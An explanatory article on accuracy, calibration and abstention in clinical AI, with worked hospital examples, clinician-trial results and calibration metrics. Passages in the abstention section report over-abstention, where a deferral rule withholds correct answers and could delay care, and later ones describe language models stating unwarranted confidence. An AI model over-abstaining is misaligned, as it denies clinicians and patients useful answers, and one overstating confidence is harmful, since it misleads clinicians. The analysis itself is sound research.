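# Calibration and abstention in clinical AI, and why accuracy alone does not show that a system is safe

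## What do accuracy, calibration and abstention mean in a clinical system?

Clinical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes information about a patient and returns a diagnosis, a forecast or advice. In 2024 about seven in ten American hospitals reported using predictive models within their electronic records. Studies of such software usually report its accuracy, the share of all cases in which its answer is correct. A clinician treating one patient needs to know whether the answer for that patient is correct, and calibration and abstention are both relevant to this. Calibration is how closely the probabilities a system gives match the observed frequencies. Abstention is withholding an answer.

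Clinical systems come in three broad kinds. A risk score uses figures from the hospital record, such as age, heart rate and laboratory results, to compute the probability of an event, such as an inpatient developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in the next few hours. An image classifier assigns a picture, such as a chest X-ray, to a category such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A language model, the technology behind medical chatbots, is trained on text and answers in words. A doctor or patient can ask it almost anything.

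Language models now do very well on written tests. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 model set-ups on the 1,273 test questions of MedQA, a collection of American medical examination questions. The best set-up answered 96.86% correctly, which leaves 40 wrong answers, and the score does not show which answers those are.

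### Accuracy and related measures

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) works through an example from ovarian surgery. ADNEX is a risk score that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before a woman has an operation. The data cover 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. Surgeons often use a threshold of 10%, above which a woman counts as high risk and may need more extensive surgery. At that threshold ADNEX flagged 578 women, 414 with a malignant tumour and 164 with a benign one. Among the 316 women it did not flag, 296 had a benign tumour and 20 a malignant one. The common measures all come from these four counts.

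| Measure | What it counts | ADNEX at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct classifications among all women | 710 of 894 (79%) |
| Sensitivity | Flagged women among those with a malignant tumour | 414 of 434 (95%) |
| Specificity | Unflagged women among those with a benign tumour | 296 of 460 (64%) |
| Positive predictive value | Malignant tumours among the flagged women | 414 of 578 (72%) |

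Sensitivity and specificity measure how often a system is right among women with and without the disease, but nobody knows which group a woman belongs to when her score appears. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged women who have the disease, so it is the figure a surgeon can use. However, it changes with how common the disease is, and it is an average over all flagged women, from those with a predicted risk just above 10% to those close to certainty. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, points out that accuracy can also make a system look better than it is when a condition is rare. If one person in 100 has the condition, software that always answers "healthy" is right in 99% of cases but misses everyone who has it.

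Discrimination is how well a score ranks patients with the outcome above those without it, and it does not depend on a threshold. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. When the outcome is a malignant tumour, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with a malignant tumour has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman with a benign one. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

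### Confidence and calibration

A system's confidence is the probability it gives of being right or of an outcome occurring. The system may state this probability, or a user may be able to read it from the output. A risk score's output is already a probability, such as a 30% chance of sepsis. An image classifier typically computes a probability for each category and returns the most probable category.

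A confidence figure is harder to get from a language model. A user can ask for one, and the model will write "90% sure" after its answer. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested 12 models that answer questions about medical images and estimated confidence in other ways. They used the probabilities that the model computes for the words of its answer, counted how often repeated runs gave the same answer, and measured how widely the repeated answers scattered after a second program had converted them into points in space.

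A system is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. Of the patients to whom a sepsis score gives a 30% risk, about 30 in 100 should develop sepsis. Good discrimination does not guarantee calibration. Van Calster and colleagues illustrate this by imagining that every ADNEX probability is divided by 100. The women would still be ranked in the same order, and the AUROC would still be 0.91, but a woman at extremely high risk of cancer would now show a risk below 1% and fall under the threshold for extensive surgery. In the real data, the estimates were too low, with 23% more malignant tumours than the probabilities implied.

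Errors of this kind change who gets treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British scores for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham, using a validation study of two million patients. The scores' AUROCs were nearly identical, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. If doctors treated everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment. NICE Framingham would select 206, almost twice as many, despite its slightly higher AUROC.

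### Abstention and deferral

A system abstains whenever it withholds an answer. A chatbot abstains if it declines to give a drug dose, or if it asks about the patient's kidney function before giving one. Deferral is abstention in which the system hands the case to a clinician, as when a retinal classifier passes a blurred photograph to an eye specialist.

The simplest way to build deferral is to set a confidence threshold. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tried this with Jev, a "decision model" that chooses among listed options and returns a probability for each instead of writing text. Jev correctly answered 160 of 172 rheumatology questions from Spanish specialty-training examinations, in the original language. They then accepted only answers with a probability of at least 0.90 and treated the rest as cases for a rheumatologist.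 Two of the 130 accepted answers were wrong. The 42 deferred answers included the other ten errors and 32 correct answers.

Those 32 are cases of over-abstention, in which the rule withholds an answer that would have been correct and useful. In a clinic, over-abstention takes up somebody's time. *Ensuring trustworthy AI assisted guideline development for clinical practice*, a commentary on software that helps draft clinical guidelines, warns that a system tuned to abstain too readily could withhold sound recommendations and delay care.

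C. K. Chow described a form of abstention in 1957, a reject option for character-reading machines. *Second opinion needed* (Kompa, Snoek and Beam, 2021) argued that medical software should also be able to say "I don't know", just as physicians routinely ask a colleague about an unusual case. Yet four of the most cited medical models published since 2016, which read retinal photographs, skin lesions and chest X-rays, had no mechanism for abstaining, and their developers had not reported calibration. Kompa, Snoek and Beam wanted an uncertain sepsis estimate to prompt further laboratory tests, and a program that locates organs in MRI scans to signal high uncertainty for a patient whose organs are mirrored. In their view, the clinician could still see the estimate when a system abstains, together with a signal that a person should look at the case.

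Kompa and colleagues also asked for a measure of how stable the estimate itself is. They retrained a simple heart-disease model on 1,000 resampled versions of the same data and compared its estimates for two patients with similar average risks, 55% and 65%. The estimates had a standard deviation of 7.6 percentage points for one patient and 15.3 for the other. They took the wider spread as a reason to gather more information on that patient before making a decision. Practice seems to have changed slowly since. According to *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, most such models still provide a single figure with no indication of its uncertainty. In *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues, 2026), a Belgian radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." That is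 one clinician's experience, but it describes the gap that *Second opinion needed* identified five years earlier.

### Two invented systems

Suppose two systems each assess 1,000 patients. System A answers every case, gets 920 right and states 92% confidence each time. System B answers 850 cases, gets 816 right and abstains on the other 150. If it had to answer those too, it would get 64 of them right.

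| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with an answer | 1,000 | 850 |
| Right answers | 920 | 816 |
| Wrong answers | 80 | 34 |
| Abstentions | 0 | 150 |
| Abstentions where a forced answer would be right | – | 64 |
| Abstentions where a forced answer would be wrong | – | 86 |
| Accuracy with an answer forced in every case | 92% | 88% |
| Share right among the cases with an answer | 92% | 96% |

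A is the more accurate system. B would reach only 88% accuracy if it had to answer every case, and in normal use it gives a correct answer for 81.6% of patients. But clinicians receive only 34 wrong answers from B, compared with 80 from A. B's coverage, the share of cases it answers, is 85%, and its selective risk, the error rate among those answers, is 4%. Whether 46 fewer errors are worth 150 unanswered cases depends on the consequences of an error and of a referral.

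A states 92% confidence for each of the thousand patients and is right about 920 of them, so on average it is perfectly calibrated. But the 80 wrong answers have the same stated confidence as the right ones. A clinician with time to check 150 of A's answers would therefore have to pick them at random, and would find 12 errors on average. The 150 cases that B withholds contain 86 of the 120 errors it would make if it had to answer every case.

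A lacks error ranking, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers also measure it with an AUROC, so it is easily confused with discrimination, which compares patients who have the disease with patients who do not. The AUROC for error ranking is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. For A, every pair is a tie, so the result is 0.5, no better than chance. For B, answering counts as high confidence and abstaining as low. Its 880 right and 120 wrong forced answers form 105,600 pairs. In 70,176 of them, B answers the case it gets right and abstains on the one it gets wrong, and another 33,248 are ties, so the result is 0.82. Madrid-García and colleagues report 0.904 for Jev on the Spanish questions.

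B sorts cases well, but this does not show that it is well calibrated. If B printed "99%" beside each of its 850 answers, it would overstate its reliability by three points but sort the cases exactly as well as before. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, treat calibration and confidence ranking as separate requirements because a system can meet either one without the other.

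Real systems come close to A. In *Just how sure are you?*, Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026) tested ways of getting MedGemma, a small medical model that reads images, to state its confidence. One method, SteerConf, prompts the model several times at different levels of caution and pools the replies. On a fairly easy set of questions, its average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 5 percentage points, but its error ranking was 0.69. The researchers' own training method had a gap of 18 points and an error ranking of 0.93, though the comparison favours their method because the training material came from the same question set. They explain SteerConf's result by the fact that its stated confidence values clustered around the model's average accuracy, about 70% on these questions. The same explanation fits A. This kind of calibration depends on the mix of cases. On two harder sets,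 where the model was right 46% and 24% of the time, SteerConf's gap grew to 30 and 49 points.

Two models can also have similar accuracy and error ranking but very different calibration. In the tests by Fazla and colleagues, GPT-4.1-Mini and Qwen2-VL-7B answered 43% and 42% of the questions correctly. With confidence taken from the probability of the chosen option, their error rankings were 0.64 and 0.66. However, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 40 points for GPT-4.1-Mini and 13 for Qwen2-VL-7B.

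A safe clinical system needs calibration for decisions that rely on the probability it reports, and error ranking to identify doubtful cases. Jaeger and colleagues hold that ranking is enough when the task is only to filter cases. A developer can use a validation set to find the cut-off that leaves at most 5% errors among the accepted answers, and nobody has to interpret the probability itself. This is right for software that sorts cases without showing anyone the probability. Clinicians, however, often read it and weigh it against the harms of treatment. A rule such as "treat at 20%" only makes sense if about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% probability have the condition.

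Even when a hospital uses a cut-off only to filter answers, the test results for that cut-off apply only to the system tested. Among the 13 decision models that Freyer and colleagues examined, the error rate for answers with a stated probability of at least 0.90 ranged from 1.71% to 12.77%. If a hospital replaced one of these models with another and kept the same cut-off, the error rate among accepted answers could be seven times as high.

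## Why can a clinician see a system's confidence but not its error?

An answer is wrong if it disagrees with what the patient has or with what later happens to the patient. A doctor uses a sepsis score because nobody knows yet whether the patient will develop sepsis. The screen shows an answer, sometimes with a probability, an explanation or a list of sources. The doctor has to judge from these, and from the patient, whether to believe this particular answer.

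### Outcomes arrive late or not at all

A ten-year forecast of heart disease takes ten years to check, and many other answers are never checked. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, when they needed correct diagnoses for 324 patients with chest X-rays. Most chest conditions have no definitive test. Where one exists, doctors order it only for some patients, partly on the radiologist's recommendation. Economists call this the selective labels problem. If software wrongly clears a patient and the hospital therefore orders no further test, the error may never be recorded. Agarwal and colleagues asked five experienced chest radiologists to assess every patient and used the panel's average opinion as the correct answer. Accuracy in their experiment therefore means agreement with the panel, which is a sensible substitute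 for a definitive test but can be wrong about a patient.

Treatment hides outcomes too. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) points out that doctors can observe whether a treatment helps only in the patients who receive it. Treatment can also change the event that the system predicted. Suppose a score puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 60%, the doctor starts antibiotics, and the patient stays well. The antibiotics may have prevented sepsis, or the patient might have stayed well without them. The record looks the same in both cases, so a doctor who counts every such patient as a false alarm will underrate the score.

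A published accuracy figure does not show a clinician whether the system is wrong about a particular patient, because it describes a group of patients. Kompa and colleagues explain this limit with conformal inference, a method that returns a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one. A developer can choose the sets so that the true diagnosis falls inside 95% of them. That guarantee is an average over all patients, so it would still hold if the sets contained the true diagnosis for 98% of typical patients but only 68% of the unusual patients who make up a tenth of the group. Without further assumptions about the data, no method can in general guarantee 95% for each individual patient.

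Unusual patients are also the ones for whom a confidence figure may mislead. In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), the researcher Maximin Lange describes language models advising on patients whose circumstances their training had not covered, with the same numerical confidence as for a textbook case.

### How slowly experience corrects a false figure

Even a clinician who uses a system every day may not learn how far to trust it. Suppose the system is right only 80% of the time when it states 90% confidence. After ten such cases, there is a 38% chance that the clinician will have seen nine or ten right answers and have no reason to suspect that the system is overconfident.

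The number of cases needed depends on how often the clinician is willing to draw the wrong conclusion. Suppose the clinician accepts a 5% chance of doubting a system that really is right 90% of the time, and wants an 80% chance of catching one that is right only 80% of the time. The standard approximation for this one-sided test gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.842 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 69.

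The values 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The square roots measure how much single results vary under each assumption, and the divisor is the gap the clinician is trying to detect.

All 69 cases must have a known outcome and a stated confidence of 90%. If one such outcome becomes known each week, collecting them takes about 16 months. If the gap between confidence and accuracy is half as large, with the system right 85% of the time, the number rises to about 250 cases, which take nearly five years to collect. A software update during that time may make the earlier cases useless.

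A hospital can learn faster than one doctor by pooling outcomes. Twenty clinicians who each contribute one outcome a week would reach 69 within a month. This is a good reason to make the hospital, rather than the individual user, responsible for checking calibration. But pooling does not recover the outcomes of patients whom nobody tested. It also corrects only the average, so a hospital that finds the true figure to be 80% still does not know which fifth of the answers are wrong.

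### What informative confidence adds

If a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, a clinician with limited time can use it to decide which cases to recheck. In the example of the two invented systems above, a clinician who rechecks 150 cases would find about 12 errors if the cases were picked at random from System A, and 86 if they were the ones on which System B abstained. If the clinician gets every rechecked case right, 68 errors remain with A and 34 with B, even though B would make 40 more errors than A if both had to answer every case. To get A's errors down to 34, the clinician would have to recheck 575 cases. This calculation assumes that clinicians notice the signal and respond to it sensibly, and experiments on whether they do have had mixed results.

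### How people use the confidence they see

Much of a chatbot's computed confidence never reaches the user. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested 301 people in the United States, showing each of them 40 exam or trivia questions with a language model's answers. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Participants estimated the chance that each answer was right from the model's words alone, while the study measured the model's own confidence from the probabilities it computed. When the models gave their ordinary explanations, their confidence had an error ranking of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates reached only 0.59 to 0.60, a little better than guessing.

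The researchers then had the models write "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and varied the length of the explanation. Participants trusted answers more when the wording was more confident. They also trusted longer explanations more, although the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers kept only the ratings in which the wording matched the model's computed confidence, both calibration and error ranking improved.

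But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. Knowing that an answer is doubtful does little for someone who has no other way to find the right one. Clinicians can examine the patient again, order a test or call a colleague, so these results probably understate what they could do with the same warning.

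Agarwal and colleagues recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays with and without the probabilities from an image classifier, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The classifier saw only the X-ray. Its AUROC was 0.85, better than that of 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the classifier's, but on average their diagnoses did not improve. The clinical history did help, reducing the average distance between their estimates and the expert panel's by 4%.

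The average was flat because gains and losses offset each other. Radiologists did better when the classifier was confident that an abnormality was absent, and worse when it gave an intermediate probability. A radiologist who correctly combined the classifier's prediction with their own reading could not do worse on average, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistake. They modelled how each radiologist's estimate of the odds of disease changed after seeing the classifier's probability, and found two problems.

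Radiologists gave the classifier's probability too little weight. Their fitted weight was 0.26, where 1 is full weight, so a probability that should by itself have multiplied the odds by ten multiplied them by only about 1.8. They also treated the classifier's probability as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray. A faint shadow that had already worried the radiologist therefore counted twice. When the classifier's probability was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, whereas combining the information correctly would have lowered them.

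In this experiment, seeing an uncertain estimate made the radiologists' diagnoses worse. That is a problem for Kompa and colleagues' suggestion that a clinician could still see the estimate when a system abstains. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the software alone, unless training can correct the mistakes.

These radiologists underused the software. Automation bias is the opposite problem, a tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. As NEJM Clinician summarises it, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult GPT-4o if they wished. Physicians whose GPT-4o suggestions contained deliberate errors scored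 significantly lower than those who received error-free suggestions.

Showing an uncertainty score beside the answer does not remove the bias. In a small user study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) found that experts who saw such scores still agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Some of those predictions had low uncertainty scores, which encouraged the mistake.

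A larger trial had a better result. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomised 72 physicians with AI training into two groups that received advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the six cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Therated group scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the two additions separately, so part of the gain may come from the benchmark figure, which reminded physicians that ChatGPT makes mistakes. The result is still evidence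 that a warning about the individual case can help physicians resist bad advice.

### Why calibrated confidence can still mislead

Users' mistakes are only part of the problem. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that perfectly calibrated confidence can leave a sensible user unable to make the best decisions. A sensible user here is one who never becomes less willing to treat when the software's confidence that the patient has the disease, or the user's own, goes up.

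An invented example with 400 patients shows how this can happen. A doctor forms a low or high suspicion of disease and then sees the software's probability, which is either 40% or 60%. Each of the four combinations covers 100 patients.

| Doctor's own suspicion | Software states 40% | Software states 60% | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 of 100 ill | 75 of 100 ill | 95 of 200 ill |
| High | 60 of 100 ill | 45 of 100 ill | 105 of 200 ill |
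| All patients | 80 of 200 ill (40%) | 120 of 200 ill (60%) | 200 of 400 ill |

The software is perfectly calibrated, since 40% and 60% of the patients in its two columns are ill. The doctor's suspicion is informative too, because illness is more common where suspicion is high. Suppose treating a healthy patient is as bad as leaving an ill one untreated, so the doctor should treat any group in which more than half are ill. The best policy is to treat the groups with 75 and 60 ill patients, which is the right decision for 270 of the 400 patients.

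That policy requires a doctor who already suspects disease to treat at 40% and withhold treatment at 60%. No sensible user would arrive at such a rule. The best rule that never reverses direction treats everyone except patients with both low suspicion and a 40% figure, and it is right for 260 patients. Calibration constrains only the average of each column, so it allows the higher figure to go with less disease in the row of patients whom the doctor suspects. The theorem also applies to software whose probability is exactly right given its data, because the doctor may know things about the patient that the software does not.

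Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose fixing this by calibrating the software separately for each level of the doctor's own confidence. In the example, it would display 20%, 75%, 60% and 45% for the four groups, and the simple rule "treat above 50%" would then be right for 270 patients. However, the software would need the doctor's own estimate before it could show its figure, which adds a step to every decision. The theorem proves that such situations exist, but not how common they are in hospitals. Data from four tasks in which people made decisions with a classifier's help suggest that better-aligned confidence goes with better decisions, but the tasks may differ in other ways too.

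### Can clinicians check the reasoning or the sources instead?

If a system shows how it reached its answer, a clinician does not have to rely on its stated probability alone. They can read its chain of reasoning, look up a guideline it cites, or see which part of an X-ray influenced a classifier, and may spot the mistake directly.

There is good evidence that explanations can help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. A control group worked without AI. The other groups saw either a plain diagnosis from GPT-4, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the control group and 7.2 points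 more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. Those who saw the list of five were not significantly more accurate than the control group.

Better advice may explain part of the 7.2-point advantage, but probably not all of it. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, one more than when it gave a plain diagnosis.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* includes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone and 87.7% with the software's prediction. Adding a map of the image regions behind the prediction raised it to 88.5%, but the further gain was not significant. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians used software that let them inspect the basis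 of its predictions. Their confidence in their decisions rose significantly, but their diagnostic accuracy did not.

To make a system safer, an explanation needs to expose wrong answers. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations do this in a trial of 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, published in *JAMA* in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the trial, in which participants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. They were about 73% accurate without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when it came with a heatmap of the areas of the chest X-ray it had used.

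The researchers also built models with deliberate biases, such as one that predicted a high probability of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. A heatmap for the age-biased model might highlight low bone density, a sign of age that has no bearing on pneumonia, and a clinician who understood the map could have rejected the prediction. But accuracy still fell by 9.1 points when clinicians saw heatmaps, and the difference between the two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

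Sources look easier to check than heatmaps, since a doctor can read them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They judged whether each passage supported the model's answer and could revise their own. Average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

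The sources did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When at least one passage seemed to a majority of the physicians to support the model's answer, the answer was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when none did. But when the model was wrong, physicians who had started with the right answer abandoned it in 15 of 23 decisions where a passage seemed to support the model's answer, compared with 2 of 25 where none did.

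The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The mechanism is still plausible, because a passage can concern the right disease and drug without settling the question, and a reader who finds it relevant may stop looking. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing systems that flag a weak search for sources, or that indicate whether a passage proves the answer or only shares its subject. Either would be another confidence signal and would need the same testing as a stated probability.

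## How should calibration be measured?

A single case cannot show whether a probability was right, because a patient with a 10% risk may still fall ill. Researchers therefore check calibration by comparing stated probabilities with outcomes over many cases. Yapıcı (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, reviewed research on AI in joint replacement and could confirm such a check in only 27 of 172 studies.

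Suppose a system answers 100 medical questions. It states 95% confidence for 60 of them but gets only 48 right, or 80%, so its confidence is 15 points too high. For the other 40 it states 60% confidence and gets 24 right, which is 60%, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

### Four levels of calibration

Medical statisticians distinguish mean, weak, moderate and strong calibration, in increasing order of strictness. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* notes that a model that meets one level also meets those below it. Statisticians devised the levels for risk scores that predict an event such as sepsis, but the levels also apply to a system that answers questions, if a correct answer counts as the event.

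Mean calibration requires only that the average stated probability equals the overall frequency. In the example, average confidence is 81% and 72% of the answers are right, so the system is overconfident on average. Statisticians often express this as a calibration intercept, which they estimate from the test cases with a logistic regression:

logit P(Y = 1) = a + logit(p)

Here p is the stated probability, Y is 1 if the event occurs, and logit(p) is the logarithm of the odds, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]. The regression holds the coefficient of logit(p) at 1 and estimates only the intercept a, which should ideally be 0. A negative intercept means the probabilities are too high on average, and a positive one means they are too low. In the example, the intercept is about −0.65.

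A calibration intercept, a, is easier to interpret as a multiplier of the odds, e^a. Van Calster and colleagues report an intercept of 0.81 for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour score. Since e^0.81 is about 2.25, the odds of cancer were roughly 2.25 times the predicted odds. A predicted risk of 10% would then correspond to an actual risk of about 20%.

Developers sometimes cause this kind of error by balancing the training data when an event is uncommon, either discarding patients without it or adding copies of patients with it. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) tested three such methods on data from 3,369 premenopausal women, of whom 20% had a malignant tumour. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.80, but the calibration intercept fell from about 0.06 without balancing to between −1.32 and −1.50 with it. At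 −1.50, a stated risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of about 18%.

Weak calibration also requires the right spread. A second regression estimates two numbers:

logit P(Y = 1) = a′ + b × logit(p)

The coefficient b is the calibration slope, and its target is 1. If the slope is below 1, the probabilities are too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. If it is above 1, they are too close to the average. With a slope of 0.63 and an a′ of 0, a stated 90% would mean an actual risk of 80%, and a stated 10% would mean 20%. *Calibration*, by Van Calster and colleagues, describes a model for coronary artery disease that had this slope, and an intercept of −1.04, in 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The model overestimated risk even though the disease was more common in Innsbruck (44%) than among the patients used to develop the model (31%). A slope below 1 is typical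 of overfitting, in which a model picks up chance patterns in its training data. In the example of 100 answers, the slope is 0.39.

The intercept's sign is easy to misread. *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* describes a positive intercept as overestimation, the reverse of the convention above. Readers need to know which regression a study used to interpret its intercept.

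A model is moderately calibrated if, at every probability it states, the event occurs with that frequency. This is the everyday meaning of calibration. A calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee it, because predicted risks can be too high in one part of the range and too low in another and still produce those values.

Strong calibration requires the stated probability to match the observed frequency for every combination of patient characteristics that the model uses. System A, the invented system that stated 92% for every case, is moderately calibrated because 92% of its answers are right, but it is not strongly calibrated if it is right more often on some kinds of case than on others. A conference abstract in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, by the statisticians who defined these levels, has the subtitle "strong calibration occurs only in utopia".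 In practice, a hospital can at most check moderate calibration separately in the groups of patients that matter to it.

### The calibration plot and expected calibration error

A calibration plot, also called a reliability diagram, shows the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If calibration is perfect, every point lies on the diagonal. The example gives two points, one on the diagonal at 60% and one below it, where the stated probability is 95% but the observed frequency is 80%.

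A risk score may give almost every patient a different probability, leaving too few patients at each probability to measure how often the outcome occurred. Researchers therefore either sort patients into groups, often ten of equal size, or fit a smooth curve. For ADNEX, the curve lay above the diagonal almost everywhere, which means that the score underestimated risk at nearly every level.

The choice of groups can change the plot. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, proposed choosing them with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. It sorts the cases by stated probability and starts with each case as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower observed frequency than the group before it, the algorithm merges the two, until no such pairs remain. Researchers who use this method on the same data will draw the same plot.

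Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number. It is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the number of cases in each group (or "bin"):

ECE = Σ (n_g ÷ N) × |average stated probability in g − observed frequency in g|

In the example, this is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

Suppose a researcher merges the two groups into one wide bin. Average confidence is 81%, accuracy is 72%, and ECE is still 0.09. But the plot now has only one point, so all the answers appear about 9 points too confident. The plot no longer shows that the 60% figure is reliable and the 95% figure is not.

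Merging bins can also hide calibration error completely. Suppose 33 of the 40 answers at 60% had been right, instead of 24. The system would then be 22.5 points underconfident on those answers and 15 points overconfident on the rest. ECE would be 0.18 with two bins but 0 with one, because average confidence is 81% and 81 of the 100 answers are right.

Very small bins have the opposite problem, because chance can make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. Imagine 100 patients who all have a risk close to 50%, and a model that predicts each risk correctly. Chance alone produces an average ECE of 0.04 if all the patients are in one bin, and 0.12 if they are in ten bins of ten. When Van Calster and colleagues simulated datasets of 1,000 patients and scored the true probabilities, ECE still averaged 0.033. Two ECE figures are therefore comparable only if they come from the same bins and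 similar numbers of cases, and a small difference between them may be due to chance.

ECE also has no sign, so it doesn't show whether a score causes overtreatment or undertreatment. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues consider the calibration plot essential and ECE optional.

Some researchers use the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, which sorts patients into risk groups and returns a p-value for the hypothesis that stated and observed risks agree. The p-value does not show the size or direction of the error. *Development and internal validation of a prediction model for early identification*, which concerns kidney injury in sepsis, reports a p-value of 0.11 in the training patients and 0.002 in the validation patients. The paper attributes the second result partly to the test's sensitivity to sample size, and judges the model adequately calibrated from a visual check of the calibration curve.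 That judgment may be right, but the test did not contribute to it.

### The Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, with the outcome y coded as 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower score is better. In the example, each of the 48 right answers at 95% adds 0.05², and each of the 12 wrong ones adds 0.95². Each of the 24 right answers at 60% adds 0.40², and each of the 16 wrong ones adds 0.60². The total is 20.55, which divided by the 100 answers gives a score of about 0.206. The 12 wrong answers at 95% account for more than half of the total.

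*On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) explains that the Brier score is "strictly proper", meaning its expected value is best (lowest) only when the model states the true probabilities. Exaggerating or hedging makes the expected score worse.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the score into three parts: reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty.

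| Part | What it measures | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (lower is better) | Squared gap between stated probability and observed frequency | 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0² = 0.0135 |
| Resolution (higher is better) | How far the groups' frequencies differ from the overall frequency | 0.6 × 0.08² + 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0096 |
| Uncertainty | How mixed the outcomes are, whatever the system states | 0.72 × 0.28 = 0.2016 |

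A system that stated 72% for every answer would have a reliability and a resolution of 0, and a Brier score of 0.2016. That is slightly better than the example system's 0.2055, although such a system could not separate any right answer from a wrong one. The example system does separate them to some extent, but its overconfidence raises its score by more than this separation lowers it. If it stated 80% instead of 95%, its score would fall to 0.192. Bins matter here too when probabilities vary continuously. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023), which is about weather forecasts, warns that unstable binning also affects the reliability part.

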